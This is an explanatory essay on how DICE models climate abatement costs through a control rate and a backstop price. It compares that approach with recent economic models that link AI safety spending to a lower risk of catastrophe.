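# Climate abatement cost curves and backstop technologies as a precedent for modelling the returns to AI safety spending

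## How economists model the cost of cutting emissions and the cost of making AI safer

Climate economists often summarise the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions in a single formula, the abatement cost function. It gives the share of economic output needed to cut emissions by a given fraction below what they would be without policy. The best-known example is in DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus has published in successive versions since 1992. Its cost curve ends at a "backstop" price, the price per ton at which some carbon-free technology could replace all fossil fuels.

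More recently, economists have begun to write similar short formulas for artificial intelligence, called safety production functions. These link spending on AI safety to a lower chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The safety formulas are only a few years old, whereas climate economists have had three decades to recommend policies with their abatement cost curve, argue over its shape and compare its assumptions with the actual cost of clean technology.

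### The planner's problem

Both kinds of model use a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy's spending and wants people to be as well off as possible over time. The planner chooses how much people consume today and how much to spend on reducing future harm. As spending on protection rises, people give up consumption they value more, and each extra dollar usually buys less protection than the last. The planner increases this spending until the benefit of one more dollar of protection equals the value of the consumption given up.

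In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) base their climate model on the Ramsey model, the standard economic model of saving, in which a society consumes less today and invests in capital so that it can consume more later. They add spending on the climate as a second kind of investment. Their "cost-benefit optimal" policy balances the present value of abatement costs against the present value of the climate damage that abatement avoids. The discount rate matters a great deal because the costs come early and the benefits late. Theirs averages 3.9% a year from 2020 to 2100, so a dollar of damage in 2100 counts for about five cents in a decision made in 2020.

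*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same logic to AI in a smaller model. One representative person divides income between consumption and spending that lowers the risk of extinction. At the best split, the satisfaction lost from consuming slightly less today equals the gain from a slightly better chance of living through the coming decades. The potential losses are very different, because warming in DICE reduces output by a percentage, while extinction in Jones's model ends everyone's remaining life at once.

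A planner can also set a limit instead of weighing costs against benefits. Barrage and Nordhaus run a scenario in which policy must keep warming below 2 °C. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a cap on the monthly risk from AI combined with a deadline for each advance in AI. He reports the services that customers lose separately from the risk, and does not convert one into the other. The similarity between a temperature limit and a risk ceiling is an inference from the two set-ups. A planner with a fixed limit still needs a cost curve to know what meeting the limit costs, but no longer needs to put a price on the harm.

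Marginal analysis has critics, including some economists. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh said that the standard tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that people can price. He argued that economists are less comfortable with unlikely events of enormous scale, especially when the probabilities are uncertain. He still wanted to keep cost-benefit analysis, because without it there would be no disciplined way to account for the size of the loss.

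No such planner exists in reality, either. Barrage and Nordhaus's optimal policy assumes that every nation takes part from 2025. They call the underlying assumptions "highly optimistic" and offer the result as a benchmark for other policies.

### Control rates, cost curves and the backstop

An invented example illustrates the terms used in climate economics. An island produces $100,000 of output a year and emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants have four ways to cut emissions, each by 25 tons, and they start with the cheapest.

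| Measure | Cost per ton | Control rate so far | Total yearly cost so far | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulating buildings | $10 | 0.25 | $250 | 0.25% |
| Wind power instead of coal | $40 | 0.50 | $1,250 | 1.25% |
| Electric ferries | $100 | 0.75 | $3,750 | 3.75% |
| Synthetic fuel from wind power | $300 | 1.00 | $11,250 | 11.25% |

The control rate, written μ, is the fraction of emissions that the islanders remove, from 0 to 1. The marginal abatement cost is the cost of removing one more ton, which rises from $10 at the start to $300 at the end. This rise makes the total cost convex, and steeply enough that the last 25 tons cost twice as much as the first 75 combined. The abatement cost function gives the total cost of each control rate as a share of output.

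The synthetic fuel is the island's backstop technology because it could replace every fossil fuel the islanders burn, and its price of $300 per ton of emissions removed is the backstop price. The islanders use it only for the last 25 tons because cheaper measures cover the rest. No ton can cost more than $300 to remove, and if the backstop price fell to $150, full decarbonisation would cost 7.5% of output instead of 11.25%. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the real-world backstop as a benign zero-carbon technology that might be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power, or something nobody has discovered yet.

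Now suppose the island's government charges a carbon price of $50 per ton. Insulation and wind power cost less than this per ton avoided, so people adopt them. Electric ferries cost more, so ferry owners pay the charge and keep burning diesel, and the control rate is 0.5. The optimal carbon price is the one at which abating the next ton costs as much as the damage it avoids. If each ton does $100 of damage, that price is $100, and electric ferries are just worth having. Existing climate policies are near the bottom of the curve. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that, worldwide, they are equivalent to a carbon price of about $6 a ton, with a control rate of about 5%.

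DICE joins a curve of this kind to the rest of the economy and to the climate. It is an integrated assessment model, which Barrage and Nordhaus define as a model that combines knowledge from two or more fields in a single framework. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes DICE as the most influential of these models. It runs in five-year steps from 2020. In each step, capital, labour and productivity produce a single good for the whole world. Output causes emissions, abatement removes a fraction of them called the control rate, and the carbon that stays in the air warms the planet. Warming then destroys some output, 3.1% at 3 °C and 12.5% at 6 °C, and abatement uses up some more. People consume or invest what is left, and investment builds the capital for later steps.

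The planner in the Ramsey model chooses only how much to consume, while the planner in DICE also chooses the emissions reduction rate, as the critical review *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) points out. A computer searches for the paths of consumption and emissions reduction that give the highest discounted well-being. Barrage and Nordhaus report that their program solves 11 scenarios of 500 years each in 12 seconds on a desktop machine, which is possible only because each block of the model is so small. They attach warnings to some of the blocks, including that they fitted the damage formula to warming of 1 to 4 °C and have very little evidence beyond that range.

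### Hazard rates and safety production functions

Unlike climate policy, which cuts tons of emissions, AI safety spending reduces the probability of a catastrophe. Several models of AI risk therefore use the hazard rate, which is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for a year. With a 0.99 chance of getting through each month, the chance of getting through all twelve is 0.99^12, or about 0.886. Dividing the year into ever shorter intervals brings this to e^(−0.12), about 0.887, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

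The 0.12 in the exponent is the cumulative hazard H, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Unlike a probability, H can exceed 1. Gan takes one of his risk figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose worked example gives a 75% chance of losing control of AI during a rapid run-up to systems that outperform top human experts. That corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

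How much safety work appears to achieve depends on whether its effect is measured on H or on the probability. Halving an H of 0.12 roughly halves the probability, from 11% to about 6%. Halving an H of 1.386 cuts the probability by only a third, from 75% to 50%, although the fall in percentage points is much larger. A claim that a programme "halves the risk" is therefore ambiguous until one knows whether "risk" means H or the probability. Jones avoids the issue by using a single probability of extinction that applies once, at the end of a period of about ten years.

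A safety production function starts from safety spending or research and gives one of these quantities. An abatement cost function does the reverse, starting from the result and giving the cost. The island's table can be read in either direction. The first $250 removes 25 tons and the next $1,000 removes only another 25, which shows both convex cost and diminishing returns because they describe the same relationship.

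To be useful to a planner, the function has to specify the effect of the first dollar, the effect of the last dollar, and whether past spending counts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is 10% with no safety spending, that money could remove 6 of those percentage points, and that each billion dollars removes half of the remaining removable risk. The first billion brings the risk to 7%, the second to 5.5% and the third to 4.75%.

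In this example the first dollars do the most good, much as cheap insulation does on the island. But if the first billion went to building laboratories and training researchers who produced no results until later, the curve would start out flat. A planner who spent a small sum and saw no change would then be wrong to conclude that spending more wouldn't help.

No amount of spending brings the risk below 4%. The 6 points that spending could remove are the mitigable risk, and Jones includes a floor of this kind in his formula. The islanders, by contrast, can eliminate their emissions at a known cost. This difference rests on an assumption in each model. Barrage and Nordhaus assume a technology that removes all the emissions they count as abatable, while Jones assumes by default that spending cannot remove some of the risk.

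If only current spending lowers risk, the risk in the example returns to 10% in any decade when spending stops. If research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, meaning methods that lower the hazard of every later AI system, past spending continues to lower risk. Gan models safety research in this second way. He also writes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research lowers the hazard, so the size of the effect in his scenario is based on other people's judgments about risk. In DICE, carbon accumulates in the air, so abatement in 2025 still lowers temperatures in 2050, but it doesn't make abatement in 2050 cheaper. Barrage and Nordhaus assume that the backstop price falls by 1% a year until 2050 regardless of policy.

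Economists can estimate what safety is worth without such a function. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares a future with risky AI to a safe one that costs a fixed share of consumption every year. The term p(doom) is informal shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Even when this probability is about 1%, the very bottom of the range that AI experts give, the planner in the model would give up at least 10% of consumption a year for the safe future. This estimate is for complete safety, so it doesn't show what spending 1% of consumption would achieve. In climate terms, the paper estimates the equivalent of climate damage but has no abatement cost curve to compare it with.

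### Who has compared AI safety with climate policy

Jones first compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in the pandemic by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large. He mentions climate change only in passing, as one of the risks, along with asteroids, that other economists could study with his framework.

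In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari (2023) of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked whether climate change might be a better parallel than the pandemic, with its more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes. He found the pandemic parallel thought-provoking but noted that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that the costs of fighting it were well defined, whereas the nature of an investment in AI safety is less clear. (The title slide is dated July 2023, which must be an error, since the slides discuss Jones's 2025 model.) Citing Busch and Hsu, he put current US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at about 0.6–1.2%. The slide doesn't state the denominator, but it is probably GDP, since Lashkari compares AI investment with GDP two slides later.

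If the figure is a share of GDP, it is around the 1% a year that Jones finds justified in most of his scenarios. But it only records what one country spends now, so we can't infer the right amount to spend or the effect of a further dollar from it. The Covid figure has the same weakness, and Jones concedes that there is little sense that the 4% was optimal.

Gan borrows from environmental economics more directly. He takes the hazard rate from models of environmental catastrophe, in which the chance of disaster depends on a stock that the planner controls, and adds safety knowledge as a second stock that scales the hazard down. He also draws on Martin Weitzman's 1974 work on prices and quantities, which shows that a regulator who fixes one outcome leaves another to absorb the uncertainty. In Gan's setting, a cap on risk lets the delay vary, while a fixed division of computing power lets the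 risk vary. His companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), measures how much service an AI company's customers lose when it does more safety research, and again relates the problem to environmental catastrophe models. Gan does not list abatement cost curves among the work he draws on.

The Ramsey model also links climate economics to AI economics. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu's model of transformative technology for relying on the Ramsey framework, which the institute, an advocacy group, considers a bad habit of climate economics. The institute objects to the ethics of adding up welfare over time, so its criticism would apply to DICE regardless of how well the cost curve fitted.

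Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, calls its *GATE* model (2025) an integrated assessment model, the label climate economists use for their own models. In GATE, a planner maximises the present value of consumption. The model has modules for AI development, the automation of work and the wider economy, with optional additions for uncertainty about automation and for the benefits of AI research that investors fail to capture. It includes neither a risk of catastrophe nor safety spending. Users can cap the size of the computations that train new AI systems, as a regulator might, and see the effect on growth. Because the model contains no harm for the cap to prevent, a slowdown can only appear as a loss. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, wrote that AI research also carries dangers that the companies doing it do not bear, including loss of control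 of weapons and biohazards, so slowing it down may be good for society.

*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment show* (2026) adds AI to DICE in a model called DICE-AI. The model keeps the carbon and climate equations of the 2023 version of DICE and treats AI as a source of output that also lowers some emissions at no extra cost. Its abatement cost function still measures the cost of cutting carbon, because the paper studies AI's effect on the climate. As of October 2026, there appears to be no established literature that adapts DICE's cost curve, with its control rate and backstop, to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

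## DICE's abatement cost function and backstop price

In the 2023 version of DICE, Barrage and Nordhaus write the whole cost of cutting emissions as one equation:

Λ = θ1 × μ^2.6

Λ is the share of world output spent on abatement in a given period, and μ is the control rate. At μ = 1 the equation reduces to Λ = θ1, so θ1 is the share of output needed to remove every abatable emission. In 2020 it is 0.109062, or about 10.9% of output. The exponent is greater than 1, so the cost is convex in μ. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the equation as "reduced-form", meaning that it links the cost directly to the control rate without modelling the machines, fuels and industries in between.

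### From total cost to the cost of the next ton

The equation gives the total cost of abatement, but the effect of a carbon price depends on the marginal cost. To derive the marginal cost, suppose that output is Y dollars and that, without any policy, each dollar of output causes σ (sigma) tons of emissions. Warming already destroys some output, about 0.5% in 2020, but this makes little difference here.

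1. At control rate μ, people remove μ × σ × Y tons and pay θ1 × μ^2.6 × Y dollars.
2. Raising the control rate by a tiny amount dμ removes another σ × Y × dμ tons and costs another 2.6 × θ1 × μ^1.6 × Y × dμ dollars.
3. Dividing the extra dollars by the extra tons gives a marginal cost of 2.6 × θ1 × μ^1.6 / σ. Output cancels out.

Barrage and Nordhaus then choose θ1 so that the marginal cost at a control rate of 100% equals the backstop price, p_B. Setting μ = 1 in the last line gives 2.6 × θ1 / σ = p_B, and so

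θ1 = p_B × σ / 2.6

Substituting this into the marginal cost gives p_B × μ^1.6, so the cost of abating the next ton depends only on the backstop price and the share of emissions already abated.

The 10.9% in the equation can be derived from the other published parameters. Barrage and Nordhaus put the backstop price at $515 per ton in 2050, after a fall of 1% a year from 2020, which implies about $696 in 2020. The world emits 0.291 tons of industrial carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output. Land use and other abatable gases such as methane bring total abatable emissions to 140% of that, or about 0.407 tons. Multiplying 0.407 by $696 gives $284, and dividing by 2.6 gives $109 per $1,000 of output, or 10.9%. Industrial carbon dioxide alone would give 7.8%.

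The next table applies the formula to 2020.

| Control rate | Cost as a share of output | Cost as a share of the cost of zero emissions | Cost of the last ton removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.25% | $17 |
| 50% | 1.8% | 16% | $230 |
| 80% | 6.1% | 56% | $487 |
| 100% | 10.9% | 100% | $696 |

Abating the first half of emissions costs about a sixth as much as abating all of them, and the last fifth accounts for 44% of the total cost. Under full abatement, the average ton costs $268, which is the backstop price divided by 2.6. At a control rate of 5%, the last ton costs just under $6, which matches Barrage and Nordhaus's estimate for existing policies.

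Solving the formula for the control rate gives μ = (price / p_B)^0.625. Doubling the carbon price therefore raises the control rate by about 54%, until it reaches 100%. Early versions of DICE optimized the control rate directly because the algorithms of the time handled that more easily. Recent versions can optimize either the control rate or a carbon tax, and both give the same solution if the model has no uncertainty.

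### What the shape of the curve implies

Marginal cost starts from zero in DICE, so any positive carbon price leads to some abatement, and the planner always wants at least a little. On the invented island, the cheapest measure cost $10 per ton, so a carbon price of $5 would have led to no abatement.

The backstop price also affects more in DICE than it does on the island, where cheaper synthetic fuel left the price of insulation and wind power unchanged. In DICE, halving the backstop price halves the cost of every ton, including the first ones, because the formula contains no other price. Cheaper technology for the hardest emissions, such as those from aviation, would therefore make insulating a house cheaper in the model too. This is a side effect of using a single power function, and it makes the choice of backstop price matter even for climate policies that come nowhere near zero emissions.

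*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* explains that the backstop price fixes the level of the cost curve and the assumed exponent fixes its curvature. For a given backstop price, a higher exponent makes every ton except the last cheaper to abate. If the backstop price stayed at $696 and the exponent were 2, so that marginal cost rose in a straight line, zero emissions would cost 14.2% of output instead of 10.9%, and halving emissions would cost 3.5% instead of 1.8%.

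The equation contains only the current control rate and the current θ1. The only link between periods is a separate limit on how fast the control rate can rise. In the published version of the model, Barrage and Nordhaus set this limit at 12 percentage points every five years, based on runs of more detailed models under extremely high carbon prices. Within that limit, a 42% control rate costs no more if the rate was 30% five years earlier than if it had been 42% for decades.

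They also cap the control rate at 100% until 2120 and at 110% after that, which allows for removing more carbon dioxide from the air than the economy emits. The backstop price is the most that any ton costs on the way to zero emissions. The same equation applies above 100%, so at 110% the last ton costs about 16% more than the backstop price.

### Where the numbers come from

Barrage and Nordhaus took the backstop price from ENGAGE, a 2021 comparison of detailed process models, which represent energy technologies individually. They estimated a median marginal cost of $515 per ton of carbon dioxide, in 2019 dollars, across the scenarios in which these models reach zero net emissions. The figure is for 2050 because that is the earliest year in which most of the models can reach zero.

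The working paper describes the backstop as a single technology, but the published article calls it a set of technologies, which is closer to what the statistic measures. The $515 is the cost of abating the last ton of emissions once every cheaper option is in use, across a group of models that differ on what that last ton is. It also depends on the models' assumptions about future technology. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that estimates of the backstop's cost are controversial and that theirs is high relative to some estimates for renewables or carbon capture. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different things, since cheap solar panels alone do not eliminate the last ton of emissions from steelmaking or aviation.

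After 2050 the backstop price falls by only 0.1% a year, reaching about $490 in 2100, 30% below its 2020 level. The cost of reaching zero emissions falls much further over the same period, from 11% of output to 2.7%, because it depends on emissions per dollar of output (σ) as well as the backstop price (θ1 = p_B × σ / 2.6). Barrage and Nordhaus assume that σ falls every year even with no climate policy, and their figures imply a fall of about 65% by 2100. If σ stayed at its 2020 level, the cheaper backstop would bring the cost of zero emissions down to only 7.7% of output in 2100, so most of the reduction comes from the assumed fall in σ.

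Both declines depend only on the date, so the planner cannot speed them up. In DICE, the backstop would cost $515 in 2050 even if governments abandoned climate policy and nobody built another wind turbine, and it would cost the same if governments spent 5% of output a year on clean-energy research. A $100 carbon price produces a control rate of 30% in 2020 and 36% in 2050, and the 6-point increase is due only to the passage of time.

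The treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide is less well supported. Barrage and Nordhaus include them by simply scaling up the cost function, and they apply the same control rate to carbon dioxide and the other abatable gases. They warn that this may overstate what is realistically possible, because some sources of these gases, such as methane from cattle, are harder to control.

*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) returns to the 2016 cost function, partly because the study covers only carbon dioxide and partly because the 2023 function has no uncertainty ranges for its parameters. The study draws the exponent, the initial backstop price and that price's rate of decline from uniform distributions, whereas DICE uses a single value for each.

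### How the backstop moved from oil to carbon

Nordhaus developed the idea of a backstop two decades before DICE, for a different problem. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources* (1973), he asked whether the world was using up its oil, gas and coal too quickly. The paper appeared during the oil crisis of the winter of 1973–74 and responded to books such as *The Limits to Growth*, which argued that finite resources would end economic growth.

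Nordhaus defined the backstop technology as a set of processes, possibly very expensive, that can meet the demand for energy from a virtually infinite resource base. It guaranteed that the planning problem had a solution, because without a backstop an economy that depends on finite fuels must eventually stop. He estimated that the resources for cars would last perhaps seventy years under the technology and output of the time, while electric cars powered by breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, could run for about 100 million years.

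An example in the paper shows how a technology of the distant future can affect prices today. In the example, oil is free to extract but finite, while nuclear power, the backstop, has unlimited fuel and costs a fixed amount per unit of electricity. People use the oil first and switch to nuclear power when the oil runs out. On the day of the switch, oil is worth as much as the nuclear power that replaces it. Before then, the value of oil in the ground must rise at the rate of interest, or its owners would do better to sell it and invest the money. The value of oil today is therefore the cost of the backstop, discounted from the date of the switch. At an interest rate of 10%, a switch 23 years away makes oil worth a tenth of the backstop price today. If a new discovery doubles the wait, the value falls to a hundredth.

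Nordhaus then built a larger model of the non-Communist world's energy use over two hundred years. It finds the cheapest way to meet fixed demands for electricity, heat and transport from a list of specific resources and technologies. In the solution, the world moves from oil and gas to coal and shale oil, and by 2120 it runs entirely on breeder reactors and hydrogen. He left out solar power because its capital cost was perhaps a hundred times that of conventional equipment. He lists carbon dioxide, waste heat and nuclear waste among the possible long-run constraints on energy use, but the model puts no limit on carbon dioxide.

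The cost of the distant technologies had little effect on prices at the time. When Nordhaus made every technology that was still speculative or in development a hundred times more expensive, the price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10%. The backstop's price matters much more in DICE, where Nordhaus applied the concept to climate change. Making the backstop a hundred times more expensive there would immediately make every ton of abatement a hundred times more expensive.

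### The cost function from 1992 to 2023

DICE has used the same functional form for abatement cost since its first version, a coefficient multiplied by the control rate raised to a power. The parameters and units have changed, which makes the versions easy to misread.

| Version | Exponent | Backstop price | Units of the price | Assumed fall in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2.887 | None; zero emissions cost 6.86% of output | Share of output | None |
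| 2007 | 2.8 | $1,170 in 2005 | 2005 dollars per ton of carbon | 5% per decade at first, with a final price of half the initial one |
| 2013 | 2.8 | $344 in 2010 | 2005 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | 2.5% per five years |
| 2016 | 2.6 | $550 in 2015 | 2010 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | 2.5% per five years |
| 2023 | 2.6 | $515 in 2050, or about $696 in 2020 | 2019 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | 1% a year to 2050, then 0.1% a year |

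The 2007 backstop price looks like the highest because Nordhaus stated it per ton of carbon, but it is the lowest. A ton of carbon becomes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide when it burns, so the price is equivalent to about $319 per ton of carbon dioxide. The header of a program listing called *DICE delta version 8* links it to the book based on the 2007 version. GAMS, which makes the modelling software that runs DICE, has put the code for the 2016 version online, and that code lists the price per ton of carbon dioxide.

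In a common unit, the starting price rises with every version, from $319 to $344, $550 and $696. Inflation explains only part of this, since US prices rose by roughly 30% between 2005 and 2019. Later versions also start in later years, which makes the rise more striking because each version has the price falling over time. The modelled backstop became more expensive while solar and wind power became cheaper.

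The path of the backstop price after the starting year also changed. Under the 2016 parameters, the backstop costs about $461 in 2050 and $358 in 2100, in 2010 dollars. The 2023 price falls faster until 2050 but barely falls after that, ending the century at $490 in 2019 dollars. This difference isn't visible in the exponent or the starting price, but it makes the last stage of decarbonisation more expensive for the generations who do most of it in DICE.

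The exponent's fall from 2.8 to 2.6 between 2013 and 2016 was a smaller change. At a given backstop price, it raises the marginal cost of a 50% cut from 29% to 33% of that price. RICE, the version of DICE that divides the world into regions, has an exponent of 2.8 and a separate backstop price for each region, according to *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025).

Other economists have borrowed DICE's numbers even when they changed its formula. *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) uses a more elaborate abatement cost curve, but it takes the backstop price from the 2016 version of DICE and sets the remaining parameters to match DICE as closely as possible. Its agreement with DICE on abatement costs is therefore not independent evidence that DICE has them right.

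### Barrage and Nordhaus's defence of a simple model

*The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE)*, a description of the model by the European research project PARIS REINFORCE, criticises DICE because a single cost function cannot capture the range of options for cutting emissions in larger models such as GCAM and TIAM. Barrage and Nordhaus accept much of this criticism. They write that small models have "major shortcomings because of their simplifications", and that smooth functions like theirs can suggest that people are able to switch gradually between methods when only a few are available. In such cases they would prefer an approach that lists each process separately, as Nordhaus's 1973 energy model did, although he found that it tended to swing between extremes and already strained the available computing resources.

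They defend this by arguing that a model should suit the question. An exact replica of the world is impossible, they argue, and extra detail would often make a model less useful. If the question is how to trade consumption today against future consumption, a fairly simple model can make the trade-off clear. Studying uncertainty also calls for a small model, since the usual method is to run it thousands of times with different parameters. They say questions about tax policy, trade or international cooperation require more detail.

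This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about detail, since the 2023 curve summarises a set of detailed models, and a planner who wants to know roughly what zero emissions would cost the world may not need to know which factories change first. The answer is weaker for a planner costing a modest policy, because Barrage and Nordhaus took only the top of the curve from ENGAGE, and the exponent of 2.6 determines the cost of all smaller emissions cuts.

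It does not cover the assumption that technology improves only with the passage of time. In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus list this among the model's open issues and write that "the evidence is overwhelming that innovation responds to prices and regulations". They leave the response out because economists poorly understand its size and form, and because including it makes the model harder to solve computationally. Elsewhere in the paper, they name endogenous technological change, meaning progress that depends on what people in the model do, as one of the most important market failures that DICE omits. In the main text of the article published in 2024, they state that technological change is exogenous, or fixed from outside the model, but no longer include the remark about the evidence.

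A formula nearly as short as DICE's could include induced innovation by letting the backstop price fall with the amount of past abatement or research. Leaving this out affects the trade-off between present and future consumption, the question for which Barrage and Nordhaus defend simple models. If abatement today makes abatement cheaper in 2050, a dollar spent now buys more than the tons it removes, but that extra benefit has no value in DICE.

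## How the cost function shaped the optimal carbon price

A planner needs more than a cost curve to decide how far to cut emissions, because the curve gives the cost of removing each ton but not the damage that ton does. In DICE, the planner compares the two, which produces a carbon price that starts low and rises for a century. This path depends partly on the cost curve, but also on the discount rate and the damage estimates. One short equation separates their effects, at least roughly.

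### The condition behind the price

Removing one more ton of carbon dioxide in 2050 costs p_B × μ^1.6 dollars, the marginal abatement cost derived in the previous section, and people consume that much less that year. In return, the air holds slightly less carbon for a very long time, so later years are slightly cooler and people lose slightly less output in each of them. The discounted sum of these gains is the social cost of carbon (SCC), which Barrage and Nordhaus define as the discounted value of the change in consumption that one additional ton causes. They call it the most important single concept in the economics of climate change.

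The planner removes tons until the next one costs as much as the damage it would do:

p_B × μ^1.6 = SCC

This is the problem's first-order condition, an equation that must hold at the best policy because otherwise a small change would make people better off. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, which uses a modified DICE, gives the same condition for the standard model, with marginal abatement cost equal to marginal damage per ton in each period. A carbon price P set at the social cost of carbon leads firms to the same point, so the formula from the previous section, μ = (P / p_B)^0.625, also gives the optimal control rate.

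The formula reproduces Barrage and Nordhaus's 5% control rate for current policy. This confirms the formula but not the 5% estimate, because they seem to have used the same curve to convert between the carbon price and the control rate. For their optimal policy, which has a carbon price of $115 in 2050 and a backstop price of $515, the formula gives a control rate of 39%, the figure they report. The social cost of carbon in that run is slightly higher than the carbon price, at $125, probably because a single control rate covers both carbon dioxide and other gases such as methane, whose warming DICE calculates separately.

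These results depend heavily on the exponent. If marginal cost rose linearly, a carbon price of $115 would achieve a control rate of only 22% in 2050. With the exponent of 2.8 that Nordhaus used until 2013, it would achieve 43%.

Halving the backstop price raises the control rate by about 54%, the same as doubling the carbon price. Current policy would then cut emissions by about 8% instead of 5%, and the optimal price in 2050 would cut them by about 60% instead of 39%.

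The optimal price itself would change much less. Cheaper abatement lowers the social cost of carbon only indirectly, by limiting warming, which reduces the damage from each extra ton. In Barrage and Nordhaus's figures, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $66 if current policies continue and still $50 under the optimal policy, even though the optimal policy leaves the world a full degree cooler in 2100. A backstop so expensive that nobody abated anything would probably push the figure only a little above $66. Changing the discount rate from 5% to 1% raises the social cost of carbon from $32 to $485. In DICE, then, the price depends largely on discounting and damages, while the cost curve largely determines how much abatement results from it.

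If a planner has to meet a temperature limit, an error in the backstop price changes the carbon price in proportion. Staying below 2 °C requires a control rate of about 55% in 2050, and therefore a carbon price of $200. If the backstop cost half as much, the same control rate would require a carbon price of about $100. For a planner who weighs costs against benefits, the error mostly changes the amount of abatement instead.

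### The policy ramp

Economists call the gradual tightening of climate policy in DICE a policy ramp. In the published optimal run, the control rate rises from 5% in 2020 to 39% in 2050 and 84% in 2100. The formula implies a carbon price of about $370 in 2100.

Because abatement costs are convex, the planner starts immediately but on a small scale. The first tons cost almost nothing to remove, while the last fifth of emissions in 2020 costs between $487 and $696 a ton, far more than the damage those tons do. The backstop also becomes cheaper every year, so postponing the expensive tons saves money. The planner can rely on this because DICE assumes perfect foresight. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* notes that the planner in the 2013 version chooses abatement knowing how its price will evolve. A real government doesn't know this, so it would be taking a risk if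 it postponed abatement for the same reason.

Economic growth also makes the optimal price rise over time. In the baseline of Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper, world output grows from $118 trillion in 2015 to $774 trillion in 2100, or about 2.2% a year. Damages are proportional to output, so the same warming does more damage in a richer world. They also rise with the square of warming, so an extra ton does more harm once the planet is hotter. People in 2100 are also much richer, so giving up a dollar for abatement hurts them less. Discounting keeps today's price low because most of the harm from a ton emitted today comes decades later.

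The formula can separate the effect of the falling backstop price from that of the rising carbon price. The next table starts from the optimal run's social cost of carbon in 2020, which is $50. That would justify a control rate of 19% if the world were not starting from 5%.

| What changes over time | Control rate in 2020 | In 2050 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price rises and backstop price falls | 19% | 39% | 84% |
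| Only the carbon price rises | 19% | 32% | 67% |
| Only the backstop price falls | 19% | 23% | 24% |

If the carbon price stayed at $50, there would be almost no ramp. The falling backstop price accounts for 7 of the 39 percentage points in 2050 and 17 of the 84 in 2100. These figures are approximate because a different control path would change the warming and therefore the carbon price.

The discount rate affects how fast the carbon price rises as well as where it starts. At a constant 5%, the social cost of carbon more than doubles between 2020 and 2050, from $32 to $74. At 1%, it rises by only 43%, from $485 to $695. A planner who cares more about the future therefore starts with a much higher price and raises it by a smaller percentage.

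The early part of the ramp also depends on how fast Barrage and Nordhaus let abatement grow. They limit the rise in the control rate to 12 percentage points every five years, a crude stand-in for the inertia of energy systems. In the working paper, the control rate in 2030 is 24%, or two steps of 12 points, in the optimal run, the 2 °C run, the run with higher damages, and every run with a discount rate between 1% and 4%. The stricter runs stay at the limit for longer; with a 1% discount rate, the control rate is 48% in 2040 and 72% in 2050.

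While the limit binds, the first-order condition doesn't hold, and the carbon price stays below the social cost of carbon. In the run with a 1% discount rate, the carbon price in 2040 is $176, while the social cost of carbon is $505 in 2025 and $609 in 2050. The run with a 2% discount rate and the one with higher damages have the same 2040 price, because all three are held to a 48% control rate, which has a marginal cost of $176. Treating the carbon price in the 1% run as an estimate of climate damage would understate the damage by a factor of about three. The error would be smaller in the 2% run, where the social cost of carbon is $200 in 2025 and $289 in 2050.

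### The optimal policy in successive versions

The recommended policy has become much stricter since the first DICE, and the cost curve explains little of the change. The 1992 version did not calculate a social cost of carbon, but when Barrage and Nordhaus reran its baseline for the working paper, they got $18 a ton, compared with $61 in the 2023 model. They attribute the increase to changing scientific understanding of damages, discount rates and levels of output, and don't list abatement costs as a cause. On the 2023 cost curve, $18 would justify a control rate of about 10% in 2020 and $61 would justify about 22%.

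*Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (Glanemann, Willner and Levermann, 2020) reports that in the original 2013 version of Nordhaus's DICE model, meeting the 2 °C target would cost much more than the damage it avoids. The paper's comparison implies that optimal warming in 2100 is above 3 °C in both the 2013 and 2016 versions. The optimal temperature is about 0.2 °C higher in the 2016 version and is reached about 30 years later. Nordhaus raised abatement costs slightly for 2016, but according to the paper, this did not significantly affect his results.

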